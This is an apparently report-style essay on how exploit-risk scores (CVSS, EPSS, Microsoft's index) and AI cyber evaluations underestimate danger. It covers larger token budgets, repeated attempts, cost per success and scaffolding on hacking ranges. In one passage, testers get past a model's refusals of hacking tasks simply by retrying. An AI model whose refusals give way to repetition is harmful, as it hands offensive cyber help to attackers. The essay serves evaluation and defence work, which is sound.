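| CVSS 7 or higher, early 2025 | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% | Activity recorded in the next 30 days |
| EPSS v4, similar recall, early 2025 | 6% | 47% | about 75% | Activity recorded in the next 30 days |
| CVSS 9 or higher, January to May 2026 | 14.4% | 9.5% | 40.4% | Activity recorded in the next 30 days |
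| CVSS, top 5% of newly published flaws, 2025 | 5% | 0.26% | 12.5% | Listing by CISA in the next 180 days |
| EPSS v4, top 5% of newly published flaws, 2025 | 5% | 0.83% | 40% | Listing by CISA in the next 180 days |

The third row comes from Empirical Security's *Performance*. It means that an organisation that fixed only Critical flaws in early 2026 would have left open about 60% of the flaws attackers were using.

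EPSS v4 did much worse in the second test largely because the two tests covered different sets of flaws. Empirical Security counts activity against any published flaw, however old, and records about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, many of which have probably had public exploits for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws that CISA had not yet listed. Their test is much closer to the situation of an expert who has just received a bug report, and in it both systems missed more than half of the flaws that mattered.

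The researchers repeated the test for the first quarter of 2026, but CISA later listed only 11 of the eligible flaws. CVSS caught 4 and EPSS 3, but CVSS's lead depended on how the researchers broke ties. Most of the places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8, and breaking those ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches. Ties don't explain the 2025 result, because CVSS would have caught at most 9 however they were broken.

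Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, reach the harsher conclusion that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. Their conclusion isn't quite fair, because most exploited flaws can have low scores even when every score is right. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 100 flaws each have a 60% chance. If EPSS scores them all accurately, attackers will exploit about 100 flaws from the first group and 60 from the second, so most of the exploited flaws will have had a score of 1%.

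Each flaw in a large group can be accurately rated "unlikely" to be exploited even though the group as a whole accounts for most future attacks. For anyone deciding what to do about low ratings, this matters more than the dispute over EPSS.

EPSS is also trained on past attacks, so it can go out of date. Empirical Security reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years in use. The company expects AI to greatly increase the number of vulnerabilities that people find. If AI also makes exploits much easier to write, attackers may begin using flaws they used to ignore, and the scores for those flaws will be too low until the model has been trained on enough of the new attacks.

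### Microsoft's forecasts

Microsoft introduced the Exploitability Index in October 2008. Microsoft (2008) explained that only about 30% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year ended up with public exploit code, and that customers wanted to know which ones. Each rating was a forecast for the 30 days after a patch came out. A 1 meant that Microsoft expected exploit code that worked consistently, a 2 meant that it expected code that worked only some of the time, and a 3 meant that working code was unlikely.

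Unlike EPSS, the index depends on people studying each flaw. Microsoft's *Exploitability Index Improvements Now Offer Additional Guidance* describes how the company's engineers analyze each flaw in depth and judge whether an experienced exploit developer could exploit it. Outside security companies help check the ratings. The current version has a fourth grade, 0, for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and its ratings also reflect whether attackers have recently used similar flaws.

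A low rating on this index has never ruled out exploitation by the most determined attackers. In its original guidance, Microsoft justified giving some flaws lower priority because an attacker would need to make a "significant investment" to exploit them. Microsoft also acknowledges in its current guidance that a dedicated attacker with a lot of resources might succeed against a flaw with low exploitability. The group that broke into Ivanti's appliances made a significant investment of this kind.

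In the first month, Microsoft rated 20 flaws, nine of them a 1, seven a 2 and four a 3. Public exploit code appeared for four of the 1s and for none of the others. TahawulTech counted those four 1s and all four 3s as correct, for eight correct forecasts out of 20. It counted the 2s as wrong because Microsoft had expected at least unreliable exploit code for them. None of the 20 ratings was too low. In a five-month internal trial before the launch, Microsoft had been right about 17 of 36.

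Mike Reavey, who directed Microsoft's security response centre, was pleased with the October result. He said in *One Month Analysis* that the main measure of success was not rating a flaw lower than it deserved. By that measure, a forecast that is right 40% of the time and never too low is a good one.

Results for the first half of 2009 were similar. ITBusiness.ca (2009) reported that Microsoft gave 41 flaws a 1, the highest rating, and that 11 of them (27%) were publicly exploited within 30 days. The other 30 ratings were therefore overestimates. None of the 46 flaws rated 2 or 3 were publicly exploited in that time.

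Microsoft's experts could tell the more dangerous flaws from the less dangerous ones, but they put too many in the top group. Of the 87 flaws, 11 had public exploits within the window, and all 11 were in the top-rated group. If the ratings had carried no information, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 9,000. Andrew Storms, a security executive, called the ratings "not as good as a coin toss", but that is the wrong comparison because only 13% of the flaws had public exploits.

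A high rating may also attract exploit writers to a flaw. Some customers worried about this before the index launched. Reavey replied that several flaws rated 1 still had no public exploit after a month, so the index hadn't noticeably made things worse. One month of data is weak evidence for that, and if ratings do influence which flaws exploit writers target, the index will look more accurate than it is.

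Microsoft defended the other 30 top ratings by arguing that attackers could reliably exploit those flaws but hadn't published code for doing so. It added that the index "assesses what's possible given the latest known exploitation techniques". That defense may well be true, but it changes the rating from a forecast about the next 30 days to a technical judgment that a lack of exploits can't refute.

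Some of the overestimation also came from giving one rating to every version of a product. Newer versions of Windows had defences that older ones lacked, but the rating reflected the worst case. When Microsoft rated the newest version separately for eight months, 97 of 256 issues were less serious in that version or did not affect it. Only seven affected the newest version and not the older ones. Microsoft began publishing separate ratings in May 2011, but its current index again uses the highest rating across all versions, so many ratings will be too high for customers with up-to-date software.

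### What zero out of 46 leaves open

Zero exploits among 46 low-rated flaws looks like a perfect record, but 46 is a small sample. Suppose that every low-rated flaw has the same probability q of getting a public exploit within 30 days, and that the flaws are independent of each other. The probability that none of the 46 gets one is (1 − q)^46. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

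(1 − q)^46 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/46) ≈ 0.063

So the data are compatible with a true rate of about 6%. At that rate, about 60 of every 1,000 low-rated flaws would be publicly exploited within a month.

Adding the eleven low ratings from October 2008 lowers the bound only to about 5%. The four 3s that Reavey singled out are almost no evidence on their own, since the bound for zero out of four is 53%. To show that the rate was below 1%, Microsoft would have needed about 300 low ratings with no exploits. These figures are all a little low, because flaws in the same product often resemble each other and so aren't independent.

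The same calculation applies to AI evaluations. A model that fails a task in 46 independent attempts may still have a success rate of about 1 in 16, and an attacker who can check the results may be willing to try hundreds of times.

That bound covers only public exploits within 30 days. Attackers can also succeed later, or in secret. Let r be the probability that anyone ever exploits a low-rated flaw, and let v be the share of those exploited flaws that get a public exploit within the first 30 days. Then q = rv, so the most that Microsoft's data can show is

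r ≤ 0.063 / v

The upper bound on r is about 13% if half of the exploited flaws become known in time, and about 25% if only a quarter do.

Nobody knows v for Microsoft's low-rated flaws, but Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts give a rough idea of how many exploits come late. Of the flaws in their 2025 group, CISA listed 92 as exploited within 30 days of publication and another 40 during the following 180 days, so about 30% of the listings came too late for a 30-day count. CISA may list a flaw some time after the first attack, which would make this figure too high. But some of the 92 were probably under attack before publication, and a forecast made at publication would not need to predict those. If v were 70%, the bound on r would be 9%, before any allowance for secrecy.

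Small monthly risks also add up. A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation each month has about a 38% chance of being exploited over two years, if the months are independent. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a proposal from the US standards agency NIST, uses past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that someone has already exploited a flaw. An administrator who postpones a patch because of a low EPSS score is relying on a forecast that covers only 30 days.

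Secret exploits are harder to allow for. GOBBLES claimed to have had an Apache exploit for seven months before X-Force judged one unlikely, and if the group had never published it, that judgment would still look sound. Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete for more ordinary reasons. Mell and Spring cite a study in which attackers had exploited about 5% of all vulnerabilities, while CISA's list covered only 0.5% in December 2024. CISA includes only flaws that have a remedy and matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, which may explain most of the difference. Still, an auditor who treats every unlisted flaw as unexploited will make many mistakes.

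### How often ratings change

Microsoft (2009) reported that it had modified only one of the 140 exploitability index ratings (0.7%) it issued between October 2008 and June 2009, and described this as "a 99 percent reliability rate". How often Microsoft revised its ratings is a poor guide to how often they were right. During the first six months of 2009, about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities with the top rating had no public exploit within the forecast period, and Microsoft left nearly all of those ratings unchanged.

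Outside reviewers disagreed with the ratings much more often than Microsoft revised them. Microsoft's *the year end review well sort of* (2009) describes a review in which iDefense, a security company, examined 57 vulnerabilities and would have rated 14 of them, about a quarter, differently. Neither the disagreement rate nor the revision rate is an error rate, since iDefense could have been wrong too.

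Microsoft's policy also keeps the revision rate low. Microsoft corrects a rating if new information arrives in the first month after a patch, but not later, because by then most customers have decided what to install. This makes sense for a guide to the current month's patches, but it means the index isn't a full record of its own errors. F5 and Ivanti both took more than a month to correct their ratings, so Microsoft's policy would have left those ratings unchanged.

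The corrections Microsoft did make went in both directions. In September 2010 it fixed a flaw, CVE-2010-2738, that it thought attackers could exploit only unreliably. Softpedia (2010) reports that Secunia, a security research company, studied the patch and found that it fixed two very similar bugs in different functions, at least one of which attackers could exploit reliably. Secunia sent Microsoft its analysis two days after the patch came out, and Microsoft raised the rating to 1 within a week. At the same time, Microsoft lowered the rating of a buffer overflow in its web server from 1 to 2. It also noted that extra heap defences made code execution through a third flaw less likely on Windows Vista.

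A well-known downgrade came from OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed. In October 2022, the project announced that it would soon fix a critical flaw, and administrators prepared for something like a second Heartbleed. A week later, it published the flaw and rated it high severity instead. Organisations that tested the flaw had found that the memory layout on some Linux systems made the overflow harmless, and that common defences would usually turn an attack into a crash. X-Force and Weimer had made similar arguments when they underestimated the Apache and glibc flaws, but OpenSSL had results from several outside testers and still told people to install the update.

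CVSS scores also change, sometimes because a different organisation has supplied the score. Martinuz and Ceravolo followed CVE-2025-68613, a flaw published in December 2025. A week after publication, the available score was 9.9, from an outside provider. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had added its own score of 8.8, which the researchers used instead under their fixed rules. This lowered the flaw's rating from Critical to High and removed it from their list of the top 5%. Over the same three weeks, the flaw's EPSS score rose from 3.5% to 64%, and in March 2026 CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

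So the flaw's official severity fell while the evidence of danger grew. CVSS measures only severity, so the lower score may have been correct. A count of revised scores in the database would mix cases like this with real corrections and wouldn't show how often experts had underestimated an attacker.

### Why "not exploitable" is the unreliable label

Analysts using Microsoft's index or CVSS usually rate a flaw once and don't revise the rating. *Expected Exploitability* tried to improve on this by updating its estimate as new information appeared. The study covered 103,137 vulnerabilities published between 1999 and 2020, and drew on technical write-ups, proofs of concept and Twitter posts. It counted a flaw as exploitable if there was evidence of a functional exploit within a year of disclosure. By that measure, 32,093 flaws, or 31%, were exploitable, close to the 30% that Microsoft had found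 for its own products.

They first tested the existing scores, trying every possible threshold for each and recording the best precision. The part of CVSS version 3 that measures ease of exploitation reached at most 19%. Microsoft's index, tested on 1,100 flaws, and Red Hat's severity ratings, tested on 3,030, each reached at most 45%. Microsoft's 45% is well above the 27% from early 2009. The longer, one-year window probably helps, because some apparent overestimates were exploits that took more than a month to appear. But the study also covers more years and more sources of evidence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

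The new method uses what people publish after a flaw is disclosed, especially any proof-of-concept code. An attacker has to trigger a flaw before exploiting it, so if the code needed to trigger it is long and complicated, a functional exploit will probably be complicated too. The researchers measured features such as the number of branches in the code and the outside functions it calls, and trained a model on them together with the text of the write-ups. One month after disclosure, the model's precision was 86%, compared with 49% for the earlier methods. It got close to its best performance within ten days.

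The rise in precision from 49% to 86% shows that a judgment made at disclosure leaves out information that arrives soon afterwards. It doesn't show that the method misses fewer exploitable flaws, because precision counts only overestimates. CVE-2018-8174, a flaw in Internet Explorer, had a CVSS exploitability score lower than 91% of all such scores. Criminals later added an exploit for it to their attack kits, reportedly as a direct result of technical write-ups that researchers published after an analyst had scored the flaw.

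The researchers couldn't fully trust the "not exploitable" labels in their training data, because failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that a vulnerability can't be exploited. The same problem affects the accuracy figures for CVSS, EPSS and Microsoft's index. Some exploits appear after the researchers have stopped collecting data, and some stay secret. Others are missing because a data source doesn't cover the affected platform, as with Linux exploits in Symantec's records. The errors are therefore concentrated in the "not exploitable" label, and they are more common for some kinds of software than for others.

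To see how much this mattered, the researchers hid the evidence for 20% of the exploits and retrained the model with a correction for missing labels. Its performance barely changed, which suggests that the method can handle missing labels. However, the test doesn't measure how many exploits were missing from the original data.

Secret exploits make high ratings look less accurate than they are and low ratings look more accurate. If attackers had held secret exploits for twelve more of Microsoft's 87 flaws, ten in the top-rated group and two in the low-rated group, Microsoft's published results would have been the same. But 21 of the 41 top ratings would have been right, or 51% instead of 27%, and two of the 46 low ratings would have been false negatives.

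The obvious remedy is to attempt the exploits deliberately instead of waiting for attackers. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that does this, points out that nobody has validated CVSS or EPSS against actual exploitation attempts. EPSS, for instance, counts the existence of exploit code as a warning sign but doesn't check whether the code works. Systematic attempts would show that some flaws labeled "not exploitable" can be exploited. Flaws that weren't exploited would still be uncertain, to a degree that depends on how good the attempts were.

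## How much more can AI models do with larger compute budgets?

An attacker who wants to get further than the testers did can pay for more computing power. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word, so a token budget is also a rough spending limit. Until recently, testers had little reason to set a high budget. As AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains, older models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress, so extra tokens mostly added cost. But in hacking tests that AISI ran with the security lab Irregular, models released from about November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

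### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can spend a large budget on one long attempt or divide it among many short ones. In a long attempt, the model has time to explore, notice an error and try something else. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it has to condense the record periodically, typically by having the model write a summary and then deleting the older material.

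With short attempts, the model starts afresh each time, and one success is enough. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A tester who ran this model five times would see only failures 90% of the time, and might report that it couldn't do the task. An attacker who ran it 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Getting one success would take 50 attempts on average, which would cost about $500, since runs of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 each.

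Independence often fails, however. A model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge, or never thinks of the right approach, will fail for the same reason every time. An average success rate can hide this. Here are three sets of tasks on which a model averages 2% per attempt:

- If the model has a 2% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87% of them.
- If it has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts will solve about 49%.
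- If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others, 100 attempts will still solve 2%.

More generally, if p is the chance of solving a particular task on each attempt, the share of tasks solved within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks. That average is never higher than the formula's value at the average p. Applying the formula to a benchmark score, which is the average p, therefore gives an upper bound on the share of tasks that repeated attempts could solve, and the real figure may be far lower.

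Models often succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports hacking tests of two unnamed models by a network of government institutes. On 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode, one model had mixed results across attempts on 45 tasks (57%), and the other on 39 (49%). A single attempt at any of those tasks could have missed that the model was able to solve it. Repetition can also get past refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers only had to try again a few times.

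The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is usually easy with an exploit, because the attacker can run it and see whether it takes over the target. It is much harder for someone with 100 candidate protocols for growing a virus, two of which work, because finding those two means testing them in a laboratory. If an attempt costs c to generate and t to check, and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

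(c + t) / p

If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average when checking is free. If each check takes $2,000 of materials and labour, a success costs about $100,000, nearly all of it for checking.

Checking whether an attempt works can also reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt on a company's network has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. Attackers can avoid this risk by practising on their own copy of the software, but they rarely have a copy of a company's whole network.

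### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

The broadest test of these effects is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six of the models attempted five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, the researchers reused AISI's results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from five models on the cyber range The Last Ones. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

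On the five benchmarks outside hacking, each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, a score. In both, the model could revise its answer and submit again, up to 999 times. The software ended an attempt early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

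The table gives the average gain, in points out of 100, from raising the budget above the usual level. The last column shows the results when the team divided the larger budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain | Tasks solved: one long attempt → ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
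| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

The FrontierMath result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two extra problems per model. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam rest on 100 questions, but they also varied a lot between models.

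How much extra compute appears to help on the software benchmarks depends on the starting budget. The table shows little gain because it starts from the top of the range of budgets that other testers use. The bottom of that range is just under a million tokens for TerminalBench and about half a million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, so a tester at the low end of the range would miss a good deal of a model's capability. Readers often can't tell what budget a tester used. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of scores on the five benchmarks gave no token limit.

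Dividing the token budget among several shorter attempts helped most on the medical and general-knowledge questions, where a model can produce a complete answer quickly. In software engineering, an attempt with a tenth of the budget often ended before the model had made much progress. Ten attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks beat one only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 for Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So a tester who gives a new model many short attempts at a long task may still miss things it can do.

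The scores are also realistic only if somebody can pick out the right answer. The team gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model hadn't been told which one was correct. When the team counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a second model recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

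### Hacking tasks and time horizons

Larger budgets made a clearer difference on the capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In AISI's suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks, about six (8%) were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. That is a small share, but a tester with a smaller budget would have reported that every model failed those tasks.

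In the AISI and Irregular experiments, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. If 50 million tokens cost $10, one such attempt would cost about $250. An attacker with one valuable target could afford that more easily than a tester who has to run hundreds of tasks several times each. The trend must eventually stop, because success rates can't exceed 100%.

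The same example shows why average success rates are a poor guide to whether long or short attempts are better. Instead of making one attempt with 50 million tokens, an attacker could make 25 attempts with 2 million each. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the 5% average may come entirely from the easier tasks. If a hard task takes 10 million tokens of continuous work, 25 attempts that each stop at 2 million will all fail.

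Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is very high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible targets would do best with the budget that minimizes the cost per success. One who wants a particular target may be willing to spend far more, so testers who stop at that budget will underestimate what this attacker can do.

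Larger budgets also lengthen time horizons. AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. According to AISI, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Testers have begun to use budgets of that size. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

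The 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted statistical curve past the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours, so the true horizon could be well above or below it. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six. When AISI published its earlier horizons, it said that without this limit the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is much more reliable because it lies within the range that AISI tested. All of these figures also depend on how long the tasks take people, and AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

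A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month trend were steeper by the same amount, horizons would double every 2.9 months. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

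### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

*Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. The model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally take sensitive data from a protected database. The testers give it standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. They count how many steps it completes, so partial progress counts.

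According to AISI, no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the whole attack. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, completed an average of 22 steps, and AISI found that it was still making progress at 100 million tokens. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not solved. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, the newer version's average progress on The Last Ones levelled off before the 100-million-token limit, so it was probably stuck in the attempts it failed, and more tokens might not have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in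 that analysis, also levelled off, but at a much earlier stage of the attack.

By July 2026 the ability had spread to Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. NIST reports that it finished in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. One success in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of finishing at least once.

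AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, but both Astra models solved it cheaply. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the test, so the exact times and costs should be treated with some caution.

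AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Larger budgets can reveal a great deal about one model, but a newer model can still do things that its predecessor, here GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't do at any budget tested.

### Where extra compute does little

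HealthBench is the clearest case in which long attempts don't help. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Making ten separate attempts raised scores much more, because the models' answers varied and the best one counted. A person asking for medical advice would benefit in the same way only if they could tell which answer was best.

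Even in hacking, more tokens don't always help, and a model that runs out of tokens may have failed for another reason. Seah and colleagues tested their two models on Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag challenges. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, while the other model did so in only 19% and usually gave up by itself. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed Model E's success rate. The testers concluded that Model E was wasting its tokens on an inefficient strategy.

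This result doesn't rule out larger gains. Even for models that use tokens well, one doubling might add only about five points, and AISI's experiments went much further than that. Model E was also weak by current standards. It solved only about 10% of the Cybench tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 94% in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), although with a different setup.

Kassianik and colleagues limited spending in dollars instead of tokens. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the Cybench challenges at $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% at $2.10. GPT-5.5 needed less than $0.80 for most of the challenges it solved. An attacker can thus partly make up for a weaker model by spending more, but not if the model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before running any commands.

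The same researchers tested defensive work, in which the models searched a company's security logs for evidence of an attack. Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model ran more searches, but they yielded little useful information. If that result holds more widely, larger budgets will help attackers more than defenders. However, it comes from one model and one old public dataset.

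The best explanation for these differences is that compute helps when a model can check its own work. A model writing an exploit can run it and use the error to decide what to try next, but when answering a medical question, it can produce ten answers without learning which is right. AISI found the strongest gains in code, hacking and mathematics, where checking is easiest.

The experiments with feedback mostly support this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools for checking their answers. Resubmitting raised their scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Some of that gain may come from guessing, although McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the models could run code, feedback didn't have a statistically significant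 effect on whether they eventually succeeded. The HealthBench result fits the explanation less well, because the models had no tools there either, yet learning their scores didn't significantly help.

So when a model fails an evaluation on a small budget, the failure is weaker evidence of inability in hacking than in most biology. An attacker can see at once whether an attack on software works, and a model can use that information without help. A model planning a laboratory procedure has to wait for somebody to carry it out. But parts of biology can also be checked by computer, and a larger budget could matter just as much there.

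### The falling cost of the same capability

A result that depends on cost also becomes outdated as prices fall. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an effort costs C now, then after t years it will cost

C / 13^t

At that rate, a $10,000 attempt costs about $770 a year later and about $59 after two years. Testers may reasonably decide that few attackers would spend $10,000, but far more people could afford the same attempt a year later.

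Lower prices also raise the chance of success by allowing more attempts. Someone who can afford 10 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A year later, the same money would buy 130 attempts, which raises that chance to 93%.

AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests how unevenly costs can fall. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. This 2.5-fold drop is close to the 2.4-fold drop that Epoch AI's rate implies for four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. This 45-fold drop is much larger than the drop of about 2.9-fold that Epoch AI's rate implies.

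These comparisons cover only tasks that were easy for both models. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro made much less progress, and a lower price doesn't help an attacker if the model gets stuck.

Costs can fall even when the price per token doesn't, because newer models may need fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later.

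Much of the decline therefore depends on new models, and an attacker has to get access to them. A closed model may refuse to help, or its developer may ban the user. Open-weight models remove that obstacle, and AISI found in mid-2026 that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Even an accurate evaluation of one model can be a poor guide to what the same money will buy from another model a year later.

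Cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of checking. In the earlier example, if a $10 attempt became 13 times cheaper, the expected cost of a working exploit would fall from $500 to about $38. The expected cost of a working laboratory protocol would fall by less than half a percent, because each check would still cost $2,000.

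## How much do better tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add?

With a bigger token budget, the same model can do more work in the same scaffold. An attacker can also improve the scaffold, give the model better tools or train it further. Testers can do the same, so they need to know how much capability they miss if they skip any of these steps.

The gains are hard to compare because benchmarks use different scales. Five extra points on a mathematics test may take far more ability than five on a general knowledge quiz.

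### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and that a new tool raises its score to p\*. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that scores p\* without the tool. Then

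compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 26 times as many parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with about seven times as much compute, so the gain there is known only to be more than 7. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

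Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, which many more groups could afford.

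Expressing gains as equivalent increases in training compute can mislead, because extra training helps with almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The fine-tuning that produced InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, was worth a more than 3,900-fold increase at following instructions but gave no gain on many other language tests. Some enhancements also make the model use much more compute when it runs. One agent had a more than tenfold gain on a coding benchmark but used about 80 times as much compute per task, which accounts for part of the gain. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and don't have much confidence in any single one. However, AISI's guidance on elicitation gives a similar range, saying the techniques can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

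More importantly, these figures are harder to apply today because developers now do much of this work themselves. If a company has already trained its model to use tools and follow instructions, an attacker can't get the same gain by doing it again.

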